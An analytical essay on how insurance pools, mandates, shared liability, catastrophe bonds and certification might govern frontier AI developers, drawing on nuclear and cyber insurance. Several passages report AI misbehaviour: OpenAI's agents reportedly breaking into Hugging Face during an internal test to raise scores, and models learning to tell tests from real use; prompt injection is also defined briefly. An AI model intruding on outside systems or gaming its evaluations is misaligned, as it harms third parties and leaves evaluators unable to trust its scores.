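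Insurers also couldn't tell how well a customer protected itself. Most relied on long questionnaires. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and still have forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Technical inspections would be more accurate, but customers dislike them and can move to an insurer that asks for less. Most insurers ended up pricing by revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security saved little or nothing on its premium.

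Schwarcz and Wolff expect all of this to be harder with AI. If a criminal uses a model to write malicious software, the victim may never find out that a model was involved, and the loss then won't be recorded as harm from AI. Few insurers employ people who could examine a model, and experts don't agree on which safeguards work best. In a 2025 survey by the consulting firm Accenture, only 20% of companies were confident that they could secure their generative AI models against cyberattacks. The survey covered companies in general, so it is weak evidence about the few developers that build the most capable models.

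Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for risks such as crashes by self-driving cars, which are hard to hide and may happen often enough to count. For most other AI risks, they prefer laws that require companies to report incidents and test their systems early. They admit that regulators would also struggle to choose the right safeguards. But they think that mandatory reporting would at least produce the data, and that the government lost two decades in cybersecurity by waiting for insurers to collect it.

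Insurers' behaviour in 2026 supports the pessimists so far. Insurers have been asking to exclude AI damage from corporate policies, and an insurer that excludes the risk has no reason to pay anyone to rate it. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of these requests.

### Can an insurer manage without an accurate grade?

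Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that cyber insurers have recently improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses instead of relying only on an annual questionnaire, and agree on some basic defences that every customer must have. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard. Trout also thinks AI has an advantage over nuclear power because testers can cheaply attack a live model to see how it fails, which nobody can do with a reactor.

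*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that an insurer that can't set an accurate price can still refuse cover until a company adopts particular safeguards. It might require protection against prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page or document to hijack a model that reads it. This partly solves the problem, because the insurer only needs to know whether the safeguard is in place, and it could take its requirements from an industry body's standards. But a developer gains nothing by going beyond the minimum, and the insurer has to know that the safeguard works. Multi-factor authentication is simple and useful almost everywhere, but Schwarcz and Wolff see little agreement on any comparable safeguard for AI.

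Trout also replies that crude prices still help, and points out that cyber insurance is profitable. In 2017, the year of the very destructive WannaCry and NotPetya cyberattacks, claims came to only 32.4% of premiums. The proportion rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which he attributes to the pandemic, and has since fallen back.

Insurers are evidently charging enough overall, but an insurer could do that while charging similar companies the same price however careful they were. Exclusions for catastrophic attacks also hold down claims. Trout concedes that these totals are weak evidence of how accurately insurers price individual customers. An industry body needs that accuracy if it wants insurers to enforce its grades.

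Insurance premiums that don't reflect a company's safeguards can still discourage it from doing too much of something dangerous. Suppose an AI agent does an average of 3 cents of harm to strangers per hour of use, and safeguards costing 1 cent an hour would reduce that harm to 1 cent. An insurer that can't tell which developers have the safeguards charges them all 3 cents an hour.

| Per hour of use | Expected harm | Cost of safeguards | Developer's total cost if the insurer can see the safeguards | Total cost if it can't |
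|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards | 3 cents | 0 | 3 cents | 3 cents |
| With safeguards | 1 cent | 1 cent | 2 cents | 4 cents |

If the developer would otherwise pay nothing for the harm, the 3-cent premium stops it from selling a use that earns it 2 cents an hour and does 3 cents of damage. But the developer loses a cent an hour if it adds the safeguards, so it leaves them out. The premium also stops a use that earns 2.5 cents an hour, which would have been worth having with the safeguards.

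Trout is right that a crude price, such as one based only on a developer's scale, could slow an industry that is moving too fast, though he accepts that it might not make anyone more careful. This is a serious limitation for an industry body that grades safety, because a developer priced only by scale pays the same whether the body gives it the best grade or the worst.

The insurer also has to choose how to measure scale. Sales are easy to verify, but a premium based on them would miss the risk from internal use. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, which earned no revenue, and *Catastrophic Liability* warns that developers may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods before selling them. A premium based on computing power would catch more of this risk, but it would also rise with the computing developers use to test safety.

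### How AI models differ from reactors

A reactor changes little in the months after an INPO inspection, but an AI developer may replace its best model in that time. If the developer released a new model every four months, a grade renewed every two years, as under INPO's method, would have to cover six models. A six-week evaluation would also last about a third of the time that each model was the newest. Continuous scanning is a partial solution. Cyber insurers can do it because cloud companies already have much of the information the insurers need, but an AI insurer can test an unreleased model only if the developer allows it.

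A rater could grade the company instead of the model. It could look at how thoroughly the company tests, whether its safety staff can delay a release, and how quickly it fixes faults. INPO judges plants partly this way. Such a grade would stay current longer, but it would be less closely connected to actual losses. A well-run company could still release a model with a dangerous fault that its tests missed.

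A single fault in a widely used model can also harm many people at once, so the insurer needs to know how far a failure would spread as well as how likely it is. Suppose one developer is half as likely as its rival to release a model with a serious fault, but has ten times as many users. If the damage grows in proportion to the number of users, the safer developer has five times the expected loss. It could deserve both a better rating and a higher premium, which would be awkward for a system meant to reward safety.

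Good grades could make the concentration worse. If insurers gave a discount to businesses that used the top-rated model, more businesses would switch to it, and a fault that the rater had overlooked would hurt them all. If the rater used the same tests for every developer, one gap in those tests could make all its grades too generous. Ten years of low claims wouldn't reveal this, because claims would stay low until the fault appeared.

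An AI model may also behave differently during a test than in real use, whereas the corroded reactor head at Davis-Besse would have looked the same whether or not an inspector was in the building. The *International AI Safety Report*, by a large panel of researchers, warned in February 2026 that models were getting better at telling tests from real use. A developer can cause the difference in behavior without intending to. If it keeps adjusting a model until the model does well on safety tests, the model may end up safe mainly in situations that resemble those tests.

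The Hugging Face break-in is related evidence, because the agents apparently broke in to raise their test scores. They misbehaved during the test itself, so they weren't hiding bad behaviour from the testers. But a score obtained that way would not have measured what the testers wanted to know, and an insurer that saw only the score could not have known that.

This weakens Trout's point that AI is cheap to test. Another thousand tests won't help much if the model responds to all of them as tests. A rater could learn more by comparing the test results with records of ordinary use, including customers' conversations and the developer's internal logs. Evaluators placed inside the company might get those records. But if their grade could raise the company's premium by millions of dollars, its lawyers would have a strong reason to withhold the most revealing records.

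## Proposed insurance pools for AI developers

Several plans for insuring frontier AI developers borrow from the nuclear arrangements. They differ most in whether developers would have to join and in what would happen to a member that received a poor safety rating.

The loosest proposal is a voluntary mutual. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes a non-profit insurer that AI developers would own and use to cover one another's catastrophic losses. The lead author, Cristian Trout, works for the insurance start-up AIUC. He has more than 30 co-authors from insurers, universities and AI companies, who don't necessarily endorse every claim.

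Trout's own plan is stricter. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* he proposes that the law require a few frontier developers to buy about $2 billion of catastrophe cover each. Trout has said he finished this research before joining AIUC.

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that if one developer caused a catastrophe and ran out of money, the others would owe the remaining damages. Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, proposes combining compulsory private insurance, an industry-run pool and federal reinsurance.

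AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), by Reti and Weil, proposes that developers get coverage from investors instead, by issuing catastrophe bonds. These bonds pay a high return, but investors lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens.

| Design | Who must join | Who judges safety | What a bad rating costs | Who bears losses beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
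| Voluntary mutual | Nobody | The mutual | A higher premium, or loss of membership | The developer, then its victims |
| Trout's mandate | A few frontier developers | A mutual, or a compulsory pool of insurers | A higher premium, or refusal of cover the law requires | The developer, then victims or the state |
| Friedman's shared liability | All frontier developers | A formula using figures such as computing power and revenue | A larger share of other developers' unpaid damages | Victims, once the whole industry has run out of money |
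| Stetler's three tiers | Frontier developers | Standards for taking part | Possibly exclusion | The federal government |
| Catastrophe bonds | Nobody, unless the law makes them a condition of a licence | An independent index | A higher payment to investors | The developer, then its victims |

### From a voluntary mutual to a mandate

A mutual could pay for safety research that no single developer would fund, because its members would split the cost. Trout and colleagues also expect a mutual to be independent enough of any one member to act as a check on that member.

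Trout and colleagues don't expect ordinary insurers and reinsurers to supply most of the money, so the developers would have to. If five members each paid $200 million a year for $2 billion of cover, the mutual would collect $1 billion a year. A $2 billion loss in its first year would leave it $1 billion short, and each member would owe a retrospective premium of $200 million. With NEIL's ceiling of ten times the annual premium, the mutual could demand up to $2 billion from each member, or $10 billion in all, which is far more than insurers now offer any AI developer.

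A voluntary mutual has little power over its members, though. A developer that received a bad grade could leave and pay its own losses or use a captive insurer. NEIL's members can't easily do that, because the NRC requires on-site cover and nobody else sells it. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) predicts that member-owned insurers will appear first in sectors where companies use AI in similar ways. Those insurers would keep routine losses and buy reinsurance for larger ones, so they would depend on outside reinsurers for the losses that a frontier mutual is meant to cover.

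Trout's mandate is meant to keep developers from opting out. It would bar captive insurers and accept only insurers with a strong financial rating. It would also stop insurers from excluding the risks they most want to avoid, such as biological weapons, critical infrastructure failures, and widespread failures of AI agents.

He contrasts this with a mandate that covers many companies and many small harms, requires only about $100 million of cover, and allows captive insurers. Insurers would probably compete to sell those policies but would exclude catastrophes where they could, and the largest developers would insure themselves. I think he is right that this version would achieve little, since $100 million is about half a day's revenue for a company of Anthropic's size.

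Insurers might not sell the larger policies. Trout's conversations with them suggest that a few would offer up to several hundred million dollars of cover, for an annual premium of 6 to 10% of the policy limit. He expects the market to fail much above $500 million. He proposes encouraging developers to form a mutual, and threatening them with a joint underwriting association if they don't. In such an association, insurers jointly cover a risk that they won't cover separately, and a regulator sometimes forces them to take part. Trout expects the association to charge more than a mutual, which would return its surplus to its members.

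The mandate also depends on liability law, because a developer that courts rarely hold responsible would carry $2 billion of cover that rarely paid out. An earlier plan by Trout addresses this by making developers, and nobody else in the supply chain, liable for certain catastrophes even if they had been careful. The law would cap their liability, because Trout doubts that a cap far above about $200 billion would make anyone more careful.

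### A surcharge, a delay and a refusal

At a premium of 10% of the limit, $2 billion of cover costs $200 million a year. That rate is 20 to 200 times that of cyber insurance, which usually costs between 0.05% and 0.5% of the limit. Even so, the premium may be too small to change what a large developer does.

Suppose the industry body gives a developer a bad grade and the insurer adds a 30% surcharge, or $60 million a year. If the developer's revenue runs at $70 billion a year, in line with press reports about the largest developers, it takes in enough to cover the surcharge in about seven and a half hours.

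Suppose the bad grade reflects a fault in a new model that would take a month to fix. The new model would raise the developer's revenue by 5%, so a month's delay would cost it about $292 million in sales. The developer could pay the surcharge for almost five years before spending that much.

| What happens | Cost to the developer | Equivalent in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 30% surcharge for a year | $60 million | 7.5 hours |
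| The whole premium for a year | $200 million | 25 hours |
| A month's delay to the new model | $292 million | 36.5 hours |
| A month without selling any model | $5.8 billion | One month |

The 5% is an assumption, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. The surcharge costs more than the delay only if the new model would add less than about 1% to the month's revenue. Few developers would hurry to release a model that adds so little, and an early release may also win customers who stay for years.

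The insurer could raise the surcharge, but on a $2 billion policy the surcharge would soon exceed what the insurer's own risk justified. An extra $292 million a year is justified only if the fault adds nearly 15 percentage points to the yearly chance of a claim for the full limit. With a $20 billion limit, the same surcharge would be justified for a fault that added 1.5 points. Raising the limit would therefore do more to turn the surcharge into a real sanction than making the premium more sensitive to the grade, but insurers are already reluctant to cover even amounts well below $2 billion.

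The risk of being refused the required cover, by contrast, would give a developer a serious reason to fix the fault if the law forbade uninsured developers to sell any model. A month without cover would then cost it $5.8 billion. Even a 5% chance of that would mean an expected loss of $290 million, as much as delaying the release would cost.

An insurer's threat to shut down an AI developer may not be credible. According to Trout and colleagues, three providers account for over 80% of deployments of the general-purpose models that businesses build on. Shutting one of them down could disrupt hospitals, banks and software companies, which would complain to the politicians who wrote the mandate. The insurer would probably be as hesitant to do this as NEIL would be to close a large reactor.

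The insurer could refuse cover more easily under a narrower rule that let the developer keep selling its existing models but required separate cover for each new one. If the insurer refused to cover the faulty model until the developer repaired it, customers would still have the existing models. The developer couldn't gain the $292 million by releasing early, so the insurer wouldn't have to calculate a surcharge large enough to outweigh that gain. The rule would also need to apply to internal use, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

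### Rivals as judges

NEIL's members have usually sold electricity in different places, so one company's shutdown did not automatically bring the others new customers. AI developers, by contrast, compete for the same customers almost everywhere. If a month's delay cost one developer $292 million and its customers split evenly among four rivals, each rival would gain $73 million.

Each rival's interest in the mutual's losses might be much smaller. If the fault added a 1% yearly chance of a $2 billion claim, the expected cost would be $20 million a year, and each of five members would bear $4 million of it. A member voting on whether to insure the new model would have far more to gain from its rival's delay than from reducing the mutual's losses. It might instead approve a bad model, expecting the same favour when its own model came up for a vote.

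A mutual could limit this by letting its staff decide on cover and keeping members away from individual cases. It could hire some of those staff from the developers, much as INPO borrows engineers, to gain expertise that insurers lack. But these staff would be inspecting the unreleased products of companies that compete with their former or future employers. Outside directors and a ban on moving straight back to a developer would help, though the ban would make it harder to recruit good people in a small field.

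The compulsory insurers' pool avoids the conflict of interest because its members don't sell AI models. Trout thinks a mutual would do more to prevent losses and ranks the pool second. I am less sure of that ranking for AI because the mutuals with the best records mostly insure firms that have less to gain when the mutual refuses a fellow member. The law firms' mutual is the best counterexample, but it helps firms prevent mistakes and doesn't decide whether a rival may offer a new service.

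Governments could supply part of the grade. Trout and colleagues suggest that agencies which secretly test whether models can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks could give insurers a summary score. No private evaluator can run all those tests, and rival developers would have no part in them. But the insurer couldn't check the score, and a developer that received a bad one might never learn exactly why.

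Antitrust law is another obstacle, as it was for INPO's founders. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements between developers would probably survive a challenge, but he would add an explicit exemption to be safe. The exemption would need careful wording, because a broad one could also protect developers that agreed to delay releases for profit or to keep a newcomer out.

### Shared liability among five developers

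Friedman's plan puts pressure on developers without requiring them to form an insurer. He bases it on state guaranty associations, in which healthy insurance companies pay the claims of one that has failed. A developer that caused a catastrophe would normally have to pay all it could before the other developers owed anything. The others would then split the remainder according to how risky each was.

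The example below uses five hypothetical developers whose weights add up to 100. The developer at fault drops out of the calculation once it has paid what it can.

| Developer | Most it can pay | Risk weight | Bill if E causes $100 billion of harm | Bill if A causes $500 billion of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $150 billion | 35 | $35 billion | $150 billion |
| B | $120 billion | 25 | $25 billion | $135 billion |
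| C | $80 billion | 20 | $20 billion | $108 billion |
| D | $60 billion | 15 | $15 billion | $81 billion |
| E | $5 billion | 5 | $5 billion | $27 billion |

If E, the smallest developer, causes $100 billion of harm, its victims recover the full amount instead of the $5 billion that E could pay. If A causes $500 billion of harm, every other developer owes more than it can pay. All five together have only $415 billion, so the industry goes bankrupt and $85 billion of the harm is still uncompensated.

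The plan would give E's rivals a strong financial interest in E's safety. Suppose E has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion accident, and a precaution costing $20 million a year would prevent it. E's own expected loss is only $5 million a year, so it wouldn't buy the precaution. But A's expected bill is $35 million a year, so A would gain by paying for the precaution itself. Unlike the owner of one reactor among 95, A would bear a large enough share of the loss to act alone.

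However, A couldn't make E accept the precaution. Friedman expects the developers to agree on audits and safety practices, or to form mutuals that offer basic cover to firms that meet minimum standards and more cover to firms that exceed them. A might also decide that the cheapest way to remove the danger is to buy E or lobby to close it.

The plan is stricter on the developer at fault than the Price-Anderson Act is on a reactor owner. If Developer A caused $100 billion of harm, it would pay the full amount, rather than the $20 billion it would pay under equal sharing. Friedman is therefore right that sharing need not add much moral hazard, as long as the developer at fault pays first.

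Friedman would relax that rule in some cases, because everyone could be worse off if a developer went bankrupt when it was close to a major safety discovery. A law might, for example, make the other developers pay everything above $10 billion. A would then pay $10 billion for its $100 billion accident and the others would pay $90 billion, which would greatly weaken A's incentive to be careful. Friedman suggests treating the $90 billion as a loan that A must repay, or denying A government grants afterwards. Repayment would restore most of the incentive if A survived and the others could collect.

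An industry body's grade would have little effect here. If a bad grade raised D's weight from 15 to 20, D's share of the cost of E's accident would rise from $15 billion to $19 billion. At a 1 in 1,000 chance of that accident each year, this adds $4 million to D's expected annual cost, or about half an hour of revenue for a developer earning $70 billion a year. The formula Friedman has in mind uses computing power, model size and revenue, which mostly measure how much a developer does rather than how carefully, so it could give a small, reckless company like E the lowest weight.

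The result also depends on courts, as Friedman acknowledges. If E had only a 20% chance of being held liable for the accident, A's expected bill would fall from $35 million to $7 million a year. A would then have no financial reason to pay for the $20 million precaution.

### Bonds, reinsurance and government cover

Under Stetler's plan, the federal government would cover the largest losses, and the industry's pool would cover recurring losses that fall short of a catastrophe. In the nuclear system, by contrast, reactor owners share only enormous losses. Recurring losses are easier to predict and price, but the largest developers can already pay them, so they have little need for a pool, and small developers would benefit more.

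The federal tier would help victims, but private insurers would not price the worst risks, so the charge for covering them would reflect safety only if the government set it that way. Stetler hopes the whole system would create the incentives and information needed to govern AI. I think the compulsory insurance is more likely to do this than the reinsurance above it, because an insurer has less reason to prevent its largest losses if taxpayers cover them.

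A government may end up paying for a disaster whether or not it has promised to. Trout and colleagues put the cost of the lives and property lost in the attacks of 11 September 2001 at about $56 billion in today's money, out of a total economic loss of around $150 billion. Insurers then excluded terrorism from many policies, and airlines and builders couldn't meet the insurance conditions in their bank loans, so Congress created a federal backstop for terrorism insurance. Trout and colleagues want a government to promise AI coverage before a disaster, so that it can demand security measures and premiums in return. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* rates such a backstop as having the weakest political prospects in the near term, because no AI disaster has yet forced Congress to act.

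*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes one way to set those premiums. The government would cover losses that private insurance can't, and developers would have to pay fees based on the risk they pose. Experts, including the developers' own staff, would estimate that risk in a survey. A scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum would reward answers that turned out to be more common than the respondents had predicted. In theory, this makes honesty the best strategy even when nobody can check the answers. But the method assumes that respondents don't coordinate, and the staff of five companies could easily do so.

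The fees would help pay for safety research through a matching formula:

project's total funding = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Each c is one developer's contribution. If a single developer gives $4 million, the total is $4 million and the government adds nothing. If four developers give $1 million each, the total is $16 million, so the government adds $12 million. The formula directs more government money to projects that several developers value, which suits research that helps everyone. However, developers can also get more government money by agreeing to support one another's favourite projects.

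Catastrophe bonds would bring in money from investors. They put cash into a separate company, which holds it as security, and the developer pays them every year. If the agreed disaster happens, the cash goes towards the damage. Reti and Weil assume that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would want a further four to six times that for taking the risk. The developer's yearly payment would then be:

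2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% of the cover

If five developers each spent $10 million a year, the $50 million would support $350–500 million of cover. Reti and Weil think the market might grow to $3–5 billion within years if governments required the bonds or investors gained confidence.

Part of each developer's payment would depend on an independent Catastrophic Risk Index, which an industry body could maintain. This is one of the clearest links between a safety grade and a price in the plans, but the extra charge for a worse grade would be small at the starting size. A developer with $100 million of cover would pay another $4 million a year if its rate rose from 10% to 14%.

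Defining the disaster that triggers payment is also hard. Payment could depend on a court judgment, which might take years, or on a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources. But such an event might do no harm, and a real catastrophe might not meet the definition. A third option is to pay when losses across the industry reach a certain level, which avoids arguments about who was responsible but weakens each developer's incentive to be safe.

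Trout and colleagues note that catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover, and that investors can't price an AI bond until someone has inspected the developer and estimated the risk. Reti and Weil hope that a lack of buyers would be informative, since it might mean the danger was greater than developers had assumed. It might equally mean that investors didn't understand the product, or didn't want to lose money on a bond just as their technology shares collapsed.

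### The case for replacing the regulator with insurers

Free-market writers have long wanted to give insurers this job. In 1980 the libertarian magazine Reason proposed replacing the NRC with safety standards backed by insurers. Jack Devanney now proposes that underwriters certify nuclear plants and that a plant's owner pay people near an accident according to the radiation they received.

The best argument for these pools is that an insurer loses money whether it is too lenient or too strict. If it covers a dangerous nuclear plant, it pays the claims, and if it turns away a safe one, it loses the premiums to a competitor. A regulator that approves a dangerous plant faces hearings and bad press, but one that blocks a safe plant hardly suffers, because nobody sees the electricity the plant would have made. Regulators therefore tend to ask for too much, or to write rules that suit the large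 companies they deal with every day.

This argument is a serious one for AI. Insurers could revise their policies every year, even if legislators were still debating definitions. A small developer with an unusual but safe design could look for an insurer that understood it, instead of waiting for an agency to change a rule for everyone. David Sacks's worry about fixed costs that only large companies can absorb would also matter less if insurers required safeguards in proportion to the risk.

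The argument depends on an enforceable way to make developers pay for harm. Under Devanney's plan, instruments can measure a radiation dose, and a fixed schedule can convert that dose into a payment without a long dispute over what caused an illness. No comparable method exists for AI, because it is so hard to prove how much a model contributed to a loss. Without clear liability, developers have little reason to buy insurance and insurers have little reason to demand safety.

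The free-market case also needs several insurers willing to compete for the same customer. No such market exists for AI catastrophes, and Trout's plan would almost certainly produce a single insurer. The case is strongest for companies that build products on other developers' models, because insurers already compete for some of that business. It is much weaker for the few developers that could cause a catastrophe.

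### When the insurer becomes a licensor

If the law requires insurance and only one insurer sells it, that insurer can decide whether a company may operate, which makes it a licensing authority even if it is called a mutual. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) favours this kind of control. It proposes a certificate for AI systems and argues that an uncertified system would become "uninsurable, and therefore commercially unusable."

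If an AI insurer could cancel coverage without giving a reason, as nuclear liability insurers can, it could close a business by doing so. A public agency normally has to publish its rules and give reasons, and a court can overturn its decisions. This difference should trouble anyone who prefers insurance because they distrust state licensing.

Trout considers part of the problem and suggests that regulators could control a monopoly insurer's premiums, or that developers could own the insurer. Premium control would stop overcharging but wouldn't help a developer that the insurer refused to cover. Ownership would help the members who controlled the board, and they would often be rivals of the developer asking for cover.

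The law could require written reasons for the insurer's decisions and a quick appeal to people with no stake in a competitor. It could also guarantee every developer an offer of cover at a high price, much as American states make car insurers share the drivers nobody wants to insure. This would weaken the insurer's power over developers it disliked, but a bad grade would again lead only to a higher price. At 30% of a $2 billion limit, that price would be $600 million a year, or about three days of revenue for the large developer. A government that wants dangerous models stopped would have to let someone refuse them, and that would resemble licensing no matter who made the decision.

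The ordinary premium of $200 million is about 0.3% of revenue for a developer earning $70 billion, but twice the revenue of one earning $100 million. Trout would apply the mandate only to the few companies at the frontier, and he suggests that smaller ones could buy cover in proportion to their activity. That seems sensible as long as a company's activity roughly reflects the danger it poses, but a small company that trained a model capable of designing a virus would need as much cover as a large one.

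Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and change, might be unable to get insurance, whatever their size. Ball (2025) notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that these developers often can't monitor how people use their models, and that users can remove the safeguards with little computing power. Withdrawing a faulty model would leave copies on other people's machines, so an insurer couldn't reduce its risk through later inspections. If the law required insurance, insurers' refusal to cover these developers would effectively ban open frontier models.

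Ball thought in April 2025 that the benefits of such models probably outweighed their added risks, though he accepted that this could change. Whether to ban them is a political decision, but an insurer would make it based only on possible claims. The insurer would have a strong reason to refuse to cover them, because it would not share in the gains that free models bring to researchers and small businesses.

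### Certification in return for legal protection

Under Dean Ball's own plan, the government would authorize and oversee several private bodies, each with its own methods, so that no single body could stop a developer. Developers could choose whether to be certified by one of these bodies. Certified developers would have to meet a higher standard of care and, in return, would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers misusing their models.

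The plan replaces the threat of a higher premium with a reward, protection from liability, but the strength of either incentive depends on how much liability the developer expects. Suppose customers' misuse has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm, and the developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a court would make it pay. Protection would be worth $20 million a year to the developer, far less than the $292 million that a month's delay would cost. If the law made the developer liable for all such harm, protection would be worth $100 million a year. Ball's reward is therefore worth most under the strict liability that Trout wants, but developers that earned it would have less reason to buy Trout's insurance.

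Victims of a certified model's misuse would also lose the ability to recover their losses from the developer. If a criminal used the model to help destroy a company's network, the company could seek compensation only from the criminal, who probably couldn't pay. The bargain benefits the public only if certification prevents more harm than the lost lawsuits would have deterred or paid for. The bargain wouldn't protect a developer from claims over an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, in which the developer's own agents did the damage and no customer was involved.

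Competition between certifiers could produce better methods and would give a developer an alternative if one certifier treated it unfairly. It would also let developers look for an easy certifier, as shipowners can with classification societies. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this, and government oversight could be a strong one if officials withdrew authorization from lax certifiers. But officials would first have to identify them, and they would have little evidence because catastrophes are rare.

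California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, follows a similar design. The original bill would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers a defence in lawsuits over personal injury and property damage. It did not tie certification to insurance premiums. Legislators often rewrite bills heavily, so the original text is better evidence of what its supporters wanted than of what California requires.

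### Whether private rules would displace public ones

All these plans could make it easier for legislators to do nothing. If a mutual inspected developers and paid claims, a government might never hire the experts needed to judge the mutual's work. Trout accepts this danger but thinks private and public rules can also support each other. A credible threat of regulation can keep a private body strict, and insurers sometimes lobby for tougher laws, as American car insurers did for airbags.

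His own analysis gives a reason to worry about a single insurer. Because courts judge negligence partly by what the rest of the industry does, an insurer that covered every frontier developer could keep claims down by keeping the industry's standards low. If one member invented a much better safeguard, the insurer might even discourage its use, because courts could start to expect it from the others. The insurer would still want its worst members to meet the existing standard, but it would have less interest in raising that standard. Strict liability would remove this problem, since the insurer would have to pay for harm regardless of what the rest of the industry did.

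The same insurer might lobby to keep liability narrow. In response, Trout cites a study of the American liability reforms of the 1970s and 1980s, which found surprisingly little evidence that insurers had much influence. But those insurers had many kinds of customers and faced organized opposition from victims' lawyers. A mutual owned by five of the world's richest companies would lobby alongside them, and all five would want to limit what they owed.

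Nuclear power has both private and public rules, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can read the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations' reports and order a plant to close. An AI insurance mandate could likewise give a public agency the right to see the insurer's inspection findings and act on them. The agency would still need enough engineers of its own to understand the findings.
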